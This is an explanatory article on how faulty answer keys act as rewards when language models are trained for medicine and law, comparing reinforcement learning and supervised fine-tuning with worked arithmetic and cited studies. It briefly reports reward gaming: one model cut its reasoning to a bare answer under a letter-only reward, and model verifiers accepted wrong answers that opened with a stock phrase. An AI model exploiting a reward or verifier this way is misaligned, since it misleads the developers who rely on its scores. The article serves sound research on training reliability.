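# Wrong, outdated and disputed answer keys as rewards when training AI models in medicine and law

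## How an answer key becomes a reward in medicine and law

An answer key is a stored list of reference answers, one for each question in a set. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have long used answer keys to test finished models, and now also use them to train models. The model answers a question, a program compares its answer with the one in the key (the keyed answer), and a match earns a reward that makes similar answers more likely. The method first became established in mathematics and programming. Researchers have since applied it to medicine and law, using keys based on examination answers, risk scores computed from patient notes, statutes and court judgments. Some of these keyed answers were wrong from the start. Others are out of date, apply in only one country, or record one expert's opinion where another expert would have decided differently. How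 much harm such an answer does depends partly on how developers use the key in training.

### Copying the key, or scoring against it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written answers. For each question, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the exact text of the keyed answer more probable. If the training set contains only questions and option letters, the model learns to output a letter. Someone has to supply written reasoning as well for the model to learn to reason before answering.

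Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only the question and the keyed answer. The model writes its own answer, usually after some reasoning, and each complete sampled answer is called a rollout. A verifier, which may be a few lines of code or a second language model, compares the rollout with the keyed answer and returns a number, the reward. The model never receives the keyed answer as text. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, presents it as an older method in which a fixed checking function replaces the separate model that developers had trained to estimate how good an answer was. Its RLVR training used roughly 30,000 prompts in mathematics and instruction following, and a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer none.

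The two methods often follow one another on the same questions. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese law that was trained with both. Each SFT example contains a question, reasoning and an answer, while each reinforcement learning example contains only a question and an answer. The team had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the reasoning and discarded every response whose final answer differed from the key. For a tenth of these mismatches, they gave another model the question and the keyed answer and asked for an explanation. The key therefore shaped the SFT data before it was used for any reward. Where a keyed answer is wrong, this kind of filter discards sound reasoning, and in the explanation step a model is asked to justify the mistake. This follows from the design, but the team did not measure how often it happened.

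### One training step with a correct key

The most widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to predict the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it has the model being trained answer each question several times and uses the average reward of those answers instead.

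*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints a medical licensing exam question as a sample of its training data. A woman 22 weeks pregnant has burning on urination and no sign of kidney infection, and the candidate must choose a treatment from six options. The keyed answer is E, nitrofurantoin. The worked step below uses this question and assumes that the keyed answer is correct and that there is a group of eight.

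1. The model writes eight rollouts. Three end in nitrofurantoin, two in ampicillin, two in ciprofloxacin and one in doxycycline.
2. The verifier compares each final letter with E. Three rollouts receive a reward of 1 and five receive 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. A matching rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the others has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.
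4. The algorithm updates the model. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout carries that rollout's advantage, so the three matching answers become more probable from their first word to their last, reasoning included, and the other five become less so. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for straying from a reference model keep the step small.

How strongly a question affects the model depends on how evenly its rollouts split between matching the key and not matching it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update is a direction pointing from the non-matching rollouts towards the matching ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. With k matches among G rollouts, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G. It is 0.484 in the example, peaks at 0.5 when the group splits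 evenly, and is zero when all rollouts match or none does. Across some 215,000 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put these zero-multiplier groups at 44% of all groups of eight. A wrong keyed answer that no rollout ever gives therefore has no effect through this update. It is called an inactive noisy label, while a wrong keyed answer that the model sometimes produces is an active one.

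These four steps involve no medicine and would work the same way with any other letter in the key, so anything the model learns from the reward about treating a pregnant patient comes from the keyed answer alone. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* that because the reference label directly specifies the reward, changing the label amounts to changing the training objective.

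### What the keys contain

Med-RLVR has the simplest design. Zhang and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 10,178 examination questions, using PPO instead of GRPO. The model lost one point for an answer in an invalid format, got nothing for a wrong letter, and gained one point for the keyed letter. The reward depended only on format and letter, and at one stage of training the model therefore cut its reasoning down to little more than a statement of the answer. Even so, RLVR scored about the same as SFT on the examination's own test questions when both used the same question-answer pairs for training, and about 8 percentage points higher on health questions from another source.

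Other medical answer keys are numbers. MedCalc-Bench is a collection of patient notes, each with a request for one of 55 clinical scores, such as an estimate of kidney function or of the risk from pneumonia. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) gives a tolerance of 5% either way for scores that come from an equation, so if the key is 60, any answer from 57 to 63 counts as correct. Scores that come from adding up points require an exact match. GPT-4, not a doctor, extracted the patient's values from each note, and a script computed the score. Ye and colleagues, who have used these keys as GRPO rewards, judge at least 27% of those in the test set likely to be wrong or impossible to compute.

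Treatment decisions seldom reduce to a letter or a number. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) states that the task has no exact verifier. The answer key is the treating clinician's documented plan and reasoning. A judge scores the model's recommendation against that plan. It separately scores whether the model gathered the information it needed and whether its reasoning connects that information to the recommendation. An exact match on the drug regimen earns the most credit, but a clinically equivalent alternative can earn substantial credit.

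In law, Unilaw-R1 was trained on multiple-choice questions, including some from China's National Judicial Examination of 2015 to 2021. Its reward adds three terms: 0.9 for matching the keyed answer, 0.1 for correct format, and up to 0.2 for legal validity, as rated by a second model. A response that doesn't match the key can get at most 0.3 out of 1.2. Cai and colleagues define legal validity as consistency with the same standard answer, so an error in the key affects both the answer and legal validity terms.

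*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also for Chinese law, uses a different reward for each task. It rewards the recall of a statute by how much the wording overlaps with the original. Given a set of facts, the model earns the reward for naming all the applicable provisions and no others. Case analysis uses multiple-choice questions with 16 options, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. When the model predicts the outcome of a case, a language model compares the prediction with the court's actual judgment, and a prison term, fine or probation period counts as correct if it is within 10% of the real one. The last task, drafting legal documents, has no answer key, and a trained model grades the drafts by rubric.

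### Faults in the key and faults in the verifier

A reward is a false positive when it goes to an incorrect answer and a false negative when it is withheld from a correct one. Both errors can occur even when the answer key is correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based verifier that rejects 12/36 because the key has 1/3. The paper cites an analysis of a mathematics data set in which more than 38% of the responses that such a verifier had marked incorrect were correct. Language models used as verifiers tend to make false positive errors instead. In work the paper cites, they accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

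These figures come from outside medicine and law, but the designs above could have the same problem. LegalOne counts a provision as matched if its wording overlaps with the text in the answer key by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that quotes a repealed version of an article would very probably pass if only one figure has changed since.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish such verifier errors from annotation errors, where the stored answer is wrong. They regard verifier errors as engineering problems that developers can often fix, and large-scale annotation errors as the lasting obstacle. The distinction matters when tracing the cause of bad rewards, because improving the verifier makes the rewards match a wrong key more closely.

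A single wrong answer in the key produces both false positives and false negatives. If a clerical error put A, ampicillin, in the key for the question about the pregnant patient, a verifier that worked flawlessly would still give the wrong reward to five of the eight rollouts. The two that end in ampicillin would receive 1 (false positives), and the three that end in nitrofurantoin would receive 0 (false negatives). Only the ciprofloxacin and doxycycline rollouts would be graded correctly. Sampling more rollouts does not help, because every correct answer to that question goes unrewarded until the key is corrected. Random verifier errors, by contrast, affect different rollouts each time and partly cancel over many samples.

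A key can also be correct but incomplete. In the mathematics set that Zhu and Kang examined, a check with GPT-5 Pro found that the key listed one valid answer but omitted others for 9% of the problems. An incomplete key causes false negatives but no false positives. In medicine, the same problem occurs when two drugs are equally suitable and the key lists only one.

### Four kinds of faulty keyed answer

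For training on medical and legal questions it helps to sort the faults by what has happened to the answer.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The keyed answer was incorrect when someone wrote it | A misspelt variable name in the MedCalc-Bench code gives patients with liver disease no points for it in a score of accompanying illnesses |
| Outdated | The keyed answer was correct and a new guideline, statute or ruling has superseded it | The key holds a liver disease score under the MELD-Na formula, and MELD 3.0 has since replaced that formula |
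| Bound to a jurisdiction | The keyed answer is correct in one place and incorrect in another | The key comes from China's judicial examination and the model is to advise clients elsewhere |
| Contested | Qualified experts with the same information give different answers | One judge imposed three years where another would have imposed two |

In all four cases, a developer who compares the key with a current textbook at the time of training will find a keyed answer that differs from the expected one. The remedies differ because the mismatches have different causes.

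Replacing a wrong answer in the key with the correct one fixes the problem permanently. Sometimes the correct entry is that the question has no answer. Ye and colleagues found a question that applied a sodium correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. They propose keeping such questions, changing the key to "not available" and rewarding the model for declining to answer.

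Replacing an outdated answer works only until the next revision, and the old answer may still be right for a case that arose under the old rule. The entry therefore needs a date or version number as well as a new value. Krohn-Grimberghe, who corrected more than 20 faults in the MedCalc-Bench code, lists the move from MELD-Na to MELD 3.0 under the same heading as a mistyped coefficient. This does no harm in a single clean-up, but it hides which entries will need checking again. The LegalOne team tried to exclude old law at an earlier stage, when they assembled the text from which the model first learned about law. They kept legal documents from the past five years and gave priority to provisions still in force, although a document can go out of date in less than five years.

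If an answer is correct in only one jurisdiction, the key may not need correcting. The problem is that the question doesn't name the jurisdiction, and adding it fixes the problem. Replacing the keyed answer with another country's rule would make the key wrong for the original jurisdiction.

None of this works for contested items, because any single replacement answer would be open to the same objection. A developer can instead change the rule that turns the key into a reward. LegalOne's 10% margin on sentences does this, and Li and colleagues justify it by the discretion the law gives judges. Partial credit for equivalent cancer regimens is another example. But the developer first has to know that the item is contested, and a single reviewer cannot establish that. When one physician disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, or a second physician might have agreed with it. Ye and colleagues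 had one physician recompute each disputed score, and they acknowledge that this design does not capture how much physicians differ.

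## What reinforcement learning does with a wrong answer, compared with supervised training

Whether a wrong answer key affects a model more under RLVR than under SFT depends mainly on how often the model already gives the key's wrong answer. If the model almost never gives it, SFT still teaches it, but RLVR mostly does not. If the model gives it more than half the time, GRPO strengthens it faster than SFT would at the same learning rate. Experiments support the claim about rare wrong answers, though nearly all of these experiments were done outside medicine and law. The claim about common wrong answers is based on algebra.

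### How hard each method pushes

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the key holds the wrong one. The model gives that wrong answer with probability p. Training changes p by moving the logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about −4.6 when p is 0.01. Each training method maximises some function of p. The slope of that function with respect to z, called the push here, is how far one update moves z per unit of learning rate.

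In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) derived the function each method maximises when rewards are right-or-wrong: ln p for SFT, p for plain policy gradient (the basic reinforcement learning method from which GRPO descends), and 2 arcsin √p for GRPO with a large group. By the chain rule, multiplying each function's derivative with respect to p by p(1 − p), the rate at which p changes with z, gives the three pushes.

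- SFT: the slope of ln p is 1/p, so the push is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p.
- Plain policy gradient: the slope of p is 1, so the push is p(1 − p).
- GRPO: the slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the push is √(p(1 − p)).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for GRPO from the average advantages of good and bad rollouts.

The figures in the table below were calculated for this reference from these formulas, not measured. The last column is for a group of eight instead of a large group, and averages the multiplier √(k(8 − k))/8 over the chance distribution of k, the number of matches.

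| Probability p of the wrong keyed answer | SFT | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, large group | GRPO, group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

At p = 0.01, SFT pushes towards the wrong answer ten times as hard as large-group GRPO and nearly forty times as hard as GRPO with eight rollouts. At p = 0.9, large-group GRPO pushes three times as hard as SFT. The ratio of large-group GRPO's push to SFT's is √(p/(1 − p)), which passes 1 at p = 0.5. With a group of eight, GRPO overtakes SFT at a slightly higher p. The ratio is the same for questions with more than two options.

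Plain policy gradient is weaker than SFT at every value of p, so GRPO is stronger than SFT when p is above 0.5 because it divides by the standard deviation. Reinforcement learning without that step would not have this effect.

SFT raises the probability of a wrong answer from 1% to 50% faster than large-group GRPO does, but takes longer to raise it from 50% to 90%. In units of learning rate times number of updates, SFT takes 5.6 for the first stage and 10.2 for the second, while GRPO takes 19.7 and 5.3.

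Given enough training on a single question, all three methods raise the probability of the wrong answer to 100%. Davis and Recht make this point about correct answers, explaining that the functions all rise with p and so share a maximum. The methods differ in how fast they get there, and in which question prevails when training on two of them would change the model in conflicting ways.

This calculation leaves out several features of real training runs. Developers usually set a lower learning rate for RLVR than for SFT, which shrinks every GRPO figure in the table relative to the SFT figures. The formulas also omit GRPO's cap and penalty. In SFT, p is the probability of one exact text, whereas in RLVR it is the combined probability of every rollout that ends in the keyed answer. If the SFT data include a written justification of the wrong answer, the model would rarely have produced that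 text itself, and SFT makes large updates for each word the model was unlikely to choose. RLVR instead reinforces the model's own arguments for the wrong answer.

Some developers combine the two. They sample answers from the model, keep those that match the key and run SFT on them, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Davis and Recht show that it maximises something very close to ln p. A wrong keyed answer therefore gets the full SFT push if it appears among the samples and none otherwise. At p = 0.01 with eight samples, the average push is 0.08, about three times the figure for GRPO.

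### When a wrong keyed answer has any effect

The distinction between active and inactive noisy labels comes from *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which calls a label inactive only if the model's probability of producing it is exactly zero. By this definition almost every wrong key is active, because a language model gives some probability to nearly any string. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer turns up among the rollouts. For their experiments, Yang and colleagues made inactive labels out of strings that the model was unlikely to write. They could not prepare active labels in advance, so during training they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one that the model had just given.

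An inactive label does not strengthen the wrong answer, but it wastes a group of rollouts. Rad and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which an answer that starts at probability zero in their equations stays there whatever the reward. The same is true of correct answers, so RLVR cannot teach a drug or a statute that never comes up in the rollouts.

One matching rollout is enough for a wrong key to affect the update. Suppose a clerical error had made doxycycline the keyed answer to the question about the pregnant patient. One of the eight rollouts chose doxycycline, so the mean reward would be 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation would be √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The doxycycline rollout would get an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65, and each of the other seven would get (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38, including the three that correctly chose nitrofurantoin. With the correct key, each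 of those three got +1.29. GRPO gives a lone match more weight per rollout because it is rare, whether or not it is correct. By Bay and Yearick's multiplier, the whole update would be about two-thirds as large as with the correct key.

How often such a match occurs depends on the form of the question. A model that doesn't know the answer and guesses among four options will pick the wrongly keyed one a quarter of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts miss it is then 0.75⁸ = 0.10, so at least one rollout matches the key 90% of the time. A stronger model might choose that option only 5% of the time, which still gives a 34% chance of a match each time the question is used. Over ten passes through the data, the chance of at least one match is 98%, even if earlier matches don't make the model more likely to choose that option.

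A model that is guessing is less likely to match a wrong key when the question has more options. With 16 options, as in the case-analysis questions that Li and colleagues used for LegalOne, a group of eight guesses includes a given wrong option 40% of the time. Free numerical answers lower the chance further, because the model would reach a number produced by a mistyped coefficient only by accident or by making a similar mistake.

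Wrong keys are most worrying when the model tends to make the same mistakes. An outdated key may give the answer found in most of the older textbooks and articles the model trained on, in which case p could start well above 0.5. It could also start high where another language model helped write the key, as GPT-4 did for MedCalc-Bench, if both models misread the same notes in the same way. Nobody appears to have measured p for either kind of error.

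Rewarding a wrong answer that the model already prefers removes the few correct rollouts that remain. Once the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, only 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a correct one. If someone then repairs the key and continues with GRPO, the push towards the correct answer is 0.03, whereas SFT on the repaired key would start at 0.99. By these formulas, a short round of SFT would correct an error entrenched by RLVR faster than further GRPO.

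Other questions in the training set also affect the outcome, because all of them share the model's parameters. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong labels, and tracked whether its most frequent answer to each problem was actually correct. Early in training, that accuracy rose about equally on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and only later did the wrongly labelled ones fall behind. Their correction method, Online Label Refinement, uses this early phase. Their proof of the effect holds only if updates from correctly labelled problems help on the others and the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong keyed one. In a two-answer question, the second condition means that p, the probability of the keyed answer, is below 0.5. The proof therefore guarantees help from other questions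 only where GRPO also pushes the model toward the wrong answer less strongly than supervised training does.

The experiments support the distinction between active and inactive labels, most clearly when 90% of labels were wrong. In that case, the model's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.8 before training to 36.2 with inactive wrong labels, but fell to 21.7 with active ones. When 50% of labels were wrong, the mathematics averages were nearly the same (36.1 with inactive labels, 35.5 with active), but on three tests from other subjects the model scored 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones.

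### Wrong labels in supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the model towards every wrong answer in the key, so no label is inactive, as some are in reinforcement learning. The push is strongest where the model was most confident in a different answer. The model won't necessarily repeat these errors on new questions in proportion to the wrong answers in the key.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests of three models (GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B) on three general language tasks, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels replaced. One task was to judge whether a customer review was positive or negative, a two-answer question like the one above. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the models' accuracy on new reviews by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Flipping 40% lowered it by about 16 points for GPT-2, 37 for Qwen2 and 9 for Llama-2. Typing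 errors and faulty grammar in the reviews made almost no difference at the same rates.

Random flips have no consistent direction, so a model can still learn the correct answers until the flips become nearly as common as the correct labels. In the question-answering task, where wrong answers were taken from other questions, Llama-2's score fell from 85.7 to 79.0 with 20% of the answers replaced, dropped to 52.2 at 30%, and rose to 73.9 at 40%. Because the scores vary this much, small differences between them are weak evidence. The paper also cites work in which BERT, an older language model, tolerated random label errors well but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the content of the example. Errors in a medical or legal key are more likely to be realistic in this sense, because a superseded guideline shifts all the answers that depend on it in the same direction.

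### Corrupted labels in a dementia study

The closest thing to a medical test of RLVR with wrong labels is an appendix to a dementia study. *Dementia-R1* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the clinical notes of about 3,000 patients at a hospital in Seoul. Both training stages used GRPO with groups of eight. In the first, the model read a patient's earlier notes and predicted the next score on one of three clinical scales. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, which runs from 0 to 30, a prediction within 2 points of the recorded score earned the reward. The other two scales required an exact match. In the second stage, the model predicted whether the patient would have dementia, with labels based on specialists' staging.

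A language model produced the first-stage answer key by extracting the scores from the notes. A check of 600 extracted scores found 11 errors. To test whether a worse key would matter, Kim and colleagues changed the recorded score in 30%, 50% or 70% of a 1,000-sample subset, always by more than the tolerance, and ran both stages again. The final measure was AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with dementia above one without it. It was 0.7945 with no added errors and 0.7926, 0.7929 and 0.7902 at the three error rates, a drop of at most 0.43 percentage points.

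Kim and colleagues argue that this happens because a false score usually doesn't fit the patient's history, so none of the eight rollouts matches it and the prompt yields no gradient. The share of prompts with no gradient did rise, from 71.2% with the original key to 84.0% at the highest error rate.

The filtering was incomplete, however. If no rollout had matched a false score and the unaltered prompts had behaved as before, the share of prompts without a gradient would have reached 91%. The actual share was lower, which implies that roughly one in ten of the altered prompts still pushed the model towards a false score. At the highest error rate, those would make up almost half of all prompts that had any effect, yet the final result hardly changed.

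A less encouraging explanation is that the first stage may have contributed almost nothing on this small subset, in which case corrupting it could not do much damage. In the main experiments, the same model scored 0.840 when trained on both stages and 0.799 when trained on the second alone, and the noise test started from 0.7945 with a clean key. The second-stage labels, which define what the model is finally judged on, also stayed correct throughout. Kim and colleagues ran no SFT version of the test, so it cannot show whether SFT would have done any worse.

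RLVR does not automatically filter out wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Llama models fit corrupted labels almost as quickly as clean ones. Zhu and Kang found that truly wrong annotations lowered accuracy in mathematics.

### Both methods on the same wrong labels

No known study compares SFT and RLVR on the same faulty medical or legal key. The closest is *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026), a speech recognition study that includes healthcare calls. It aimed to adapt a small model to telephone conversations that had no transcripts. Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, transcribed the calls, and its transcripts served as the key, mistakes included. In one arm, the small model learned by SFT to reproduce them. In the other, it wrote four transcripts for each utterance, and GRPO rewarded each according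 to how few words differed from Whisper's version.

The table gives word error rates (in per cent) on banking calls, measured against correct transcripts. Before this training, the small model's rate was 66.4%.

| Training transcripts | Errors in the transcripts | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.5 |
| Largest Whisper model | 14.6 | 17.2 | 12.2 | 16.3 |
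| Smallest Whisper model | 26.4 | 32.1 | 14.1 | 22.8 |

SFT and GRPO performed about equally with correct transcripts, but SFT fell far behind with faulty ones. GRPO trained on the worst transcripts still beat SFT trained on the best that Whisper produced. The pattern was the same for the healthcare calls, which had only 11.5 hours of training audio. Error rates there were 18.7% for SFT and 14.6% for GRPO with Whisper's transcripts, compared with 12.3% and 12.6% with correct ones.

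Kumar and colleagues then tracked individual errors and found that SFT reproduced nearly 100% of Whisper's wrong words. GRPO reproduced 68% where the transcript of an utterance contained a single error, and 27% where it contained eleven or more. Before training, a given wrong word appeared in only 10% to 30% of the small model's rollouts. When no rollout contains the wrong word, all of them lose the same amount of reward, and GRPO cancels this penalty by subtracting the group average.

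The 68% figure is the most relevant one for answer keys, because a multiple-choice question also has exactly one thing to get wrong. A wrong word that initially appeared in at most three of ten rollouts ended up in about two-thirds of the final transcripts. Reinforcing an active label would produce roughly this pattern, although sampled rollouts and final outputs are not strictly comparable.

Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to medicine and law. First, the reward gave partial credit, so the model could still learn from the correct words in a transcript with one wrong word, whereas a wrong option letter in an answer key contains nothing correct to learn from. Second, the learning rate for SFT was five times that for GRPO. The larger steps may explain some of the copying under SFT, though the near tie on correct transcripts suggests that GRPO had trained for long enough.

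The last column of the table matters for anyone who runs SFT and then RLVR on the same questions, as Unilaw-R1 did for Chinese law. That order gave the best result of all when the transcripts were correct, but lost much of GRPO's advantage when they were faulty. After SFT on faulty transcripts, the wrong words appeared in more than 95% of rollouts, and the spread of rewards within a group shrank from 0.06–0.09 to about 0.01. SFT had made rare errors common, so GRPO had few rollouts without them to reinforce.

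*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers trained OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems, using 361 versions of the SFT data. The versions differed in the type of error, its place in the reasoning, the share of examples affected, and whether the fault lay in the reasoning, the final answer or both. Average accuracy after SFT fell from 43.6% with clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupt. GRPO then raised accuracy to about 60% in every case, and even the model that started with the lowest accuracy finished within 2 percentage points of the one trained on clean data.

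But the GRPO stage in that study used the correct answers, so it shows that a model can recover from bad SFT data once the reward is right. It doesn't test a wrong key in the reward. The models could recover because even the badly trained ones still gave some correct answers for GRPO to reward. Kumar and colleagues used the same faulty key in both stages, and the errors largely remained. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer who can afford to check only some answers should check those used for the reward. Both tasks are very different from medicine and law, so this is only a reasonable guess.

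### An experiment that would settle it

The open question needs one starting model, one set of professional examination questions and both training methods.

1. Physicians check the keyed answers to some 10,000 multiple-choice questions, about as many as Zhang and colleagues used for Med-RLVR. They also check a separate adjudicated set, which stays out of training and serves only to measure the result.
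2. The untrained model answers each training question 64 times. This gives an estimate of p for every wrong option.
3. The team replaces 20% of the keyed answers with wrong options, chosen so that p ranges from almost zero to well above 0.5. A separate group of questions gets answers that were correct under a guideline since withdrawn.
4. The team trains the model with SFT alone, with GRPO alone and with SFT followed by GRPO, once with the correct key and once with the altered one, and repeats every run with several random seeds. Learning rates are set so that all the correct-key runs finish at about the same accuracy, which removes the main ambiguity in the speech study.
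5. For each altered question, the team records whether the trained model gives the wrong keyed answer, both to the original wording and to a paraphrase. The paraphrase separates a model that has memorised one question from a model that has learned a false rule.

Altering 20 per cent of 10,000 questions gives 2,000 altered questions. Dividing these into five bands by initial p would put 400 in each, enough to estimate the share of copied errors in a band to within about 5 percentage points. The top band will be the hardest to fill because it is made up of questions on which the model is confidently wrong. There would be more of these with a weaker starting model.

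If the algebra carries over to real training, models trained with SFT will copy errors at a high rate in every band of p. Models trained with GRPO will copy few errors in the lowest band, and their rate will match or exceed the SFT rate at around p = 0.5. If the GRPO rate is the same in every band, p does not determine the outcome. A low rate in every band would mean that the correctly keyed questions protect the model more than a calculation for a single question can show. For law, a suitable test set would be past examination questions whose governing statute has since changed, with lawyers supplying the answers under both versions.

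## How much error in the key a training run can absorb

Estimates of how much error RLVR can tolerate differ widely. Some researchers have measured a loss of accuracy with 10% of the keyed answers wrong, while others report models that kept improving with 70% wrong. A developer who trusts the second figure has little reason to pay physicians or lawyers to check a key. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies put different kinds of error into the reward. Errors that vary from one rollout to the next mostly slow training, whereas a wrong answer in the key recurs every time the model is trained on that question.

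### The robustness claims of 2025

Two papers from 2025 argued that RLVR barely needs a correct key. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained models on answers that were supposed to be entirely wrong. According to Zhu and Kang, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 mathematics problems, still rose by up to 24 percentage points and ended within 5 points of what the same model reached when trained on correct answers.

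In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues inverted the reward for a share of the questions, so that incorrect answers earned it and correct ones did not. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report the results in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. With 40% of questions inverted, the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no inversions. With 50% inverted, the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed at 30%.

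An inverted reward accepts every incorrect answer, so it pushes the model away from the correct answer without teaching any particular mistake. A wrong answer key rewards only one mistake. The two are the same only on questions with two possible answers.

The surprising gains also appeared mainly in the Qwen2.5 family. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that these models had seen the test during their original training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had it continue the text. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

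Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on them. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model's accuracy. Formatting also explained part of the earlier gains, because the untrained Qwen model scored far lower when questions were in the official chat template, and training with faulty rewards recovered most of that loss.

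Memorised test questions may not fully explain why models improve when trained on random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that a model can improve when a coin toss decides each reward, because the prompt still draws out useful behaviour and some of the random updates reinforce it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studied random rewards on training data that its researchers believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen. It attributes the effect to the cap on the size of each update, which changes how varied the model's answers are. In both explanations, the model already had the ability and the reward added no knowledge. A medical model that improves after training on a faulty key may likewise have learned nothing from that key. It is therefore fairer to compare that model with one rewarded only for answer format than with the model before training.

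### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad and colleagues, whose equations for a perfect verifier appeared in the previous section, also worked out what GRPO does when rewards are unreliable. They summarise a verifier by Youden's J, a measure that statisticians use for diagnostic tests:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct rollouts that earn the reward, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect rollouts that earn it. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that rewards answers at random has J = 0, and one that rewards incorrect answers more often than correct ones has a negative J.

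Let p now stand for the probability that the model answers a question incorrectly. A rollout then earns the reward with probability q = (true positive rate) − Jp, and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Once GRPO has divided by σ, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ. From this gap Rad and colleagues derive the equation of motion for p, in which η is the learning rate and t is training time:

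dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training, and there are three regimes.

- If J is above 0, p falls towards 0 and the model learns the correct answer.
- If J is exactly 0, p does not move in any consistent direction.
- If J is below 0, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

In the first regime, the size of J affects only how fast the model learns, a result that Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The slowdown grows as training goes on. If a verifier errs at random on one rollout in ten, J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. By the equation, a model that starts at 50% correct then needs 7.3 units of learning rate times updates to reach 90%, compared with 5.3 under a perfect verifier. To reach 99%, it needs about 46 units instead of 20. As long as the verifier rejects some correct answers, the remaining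 error shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of 1/t².

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems, sampling eight programs per problem. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped some of the results, independently for each program. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows this percentage after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs.

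| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The results clearly show the change of direction at J = 0. They give less support to the claim that noise doesn't affect final accuracy, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. The two rows at J = 0.3 differ, which suggests that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J.

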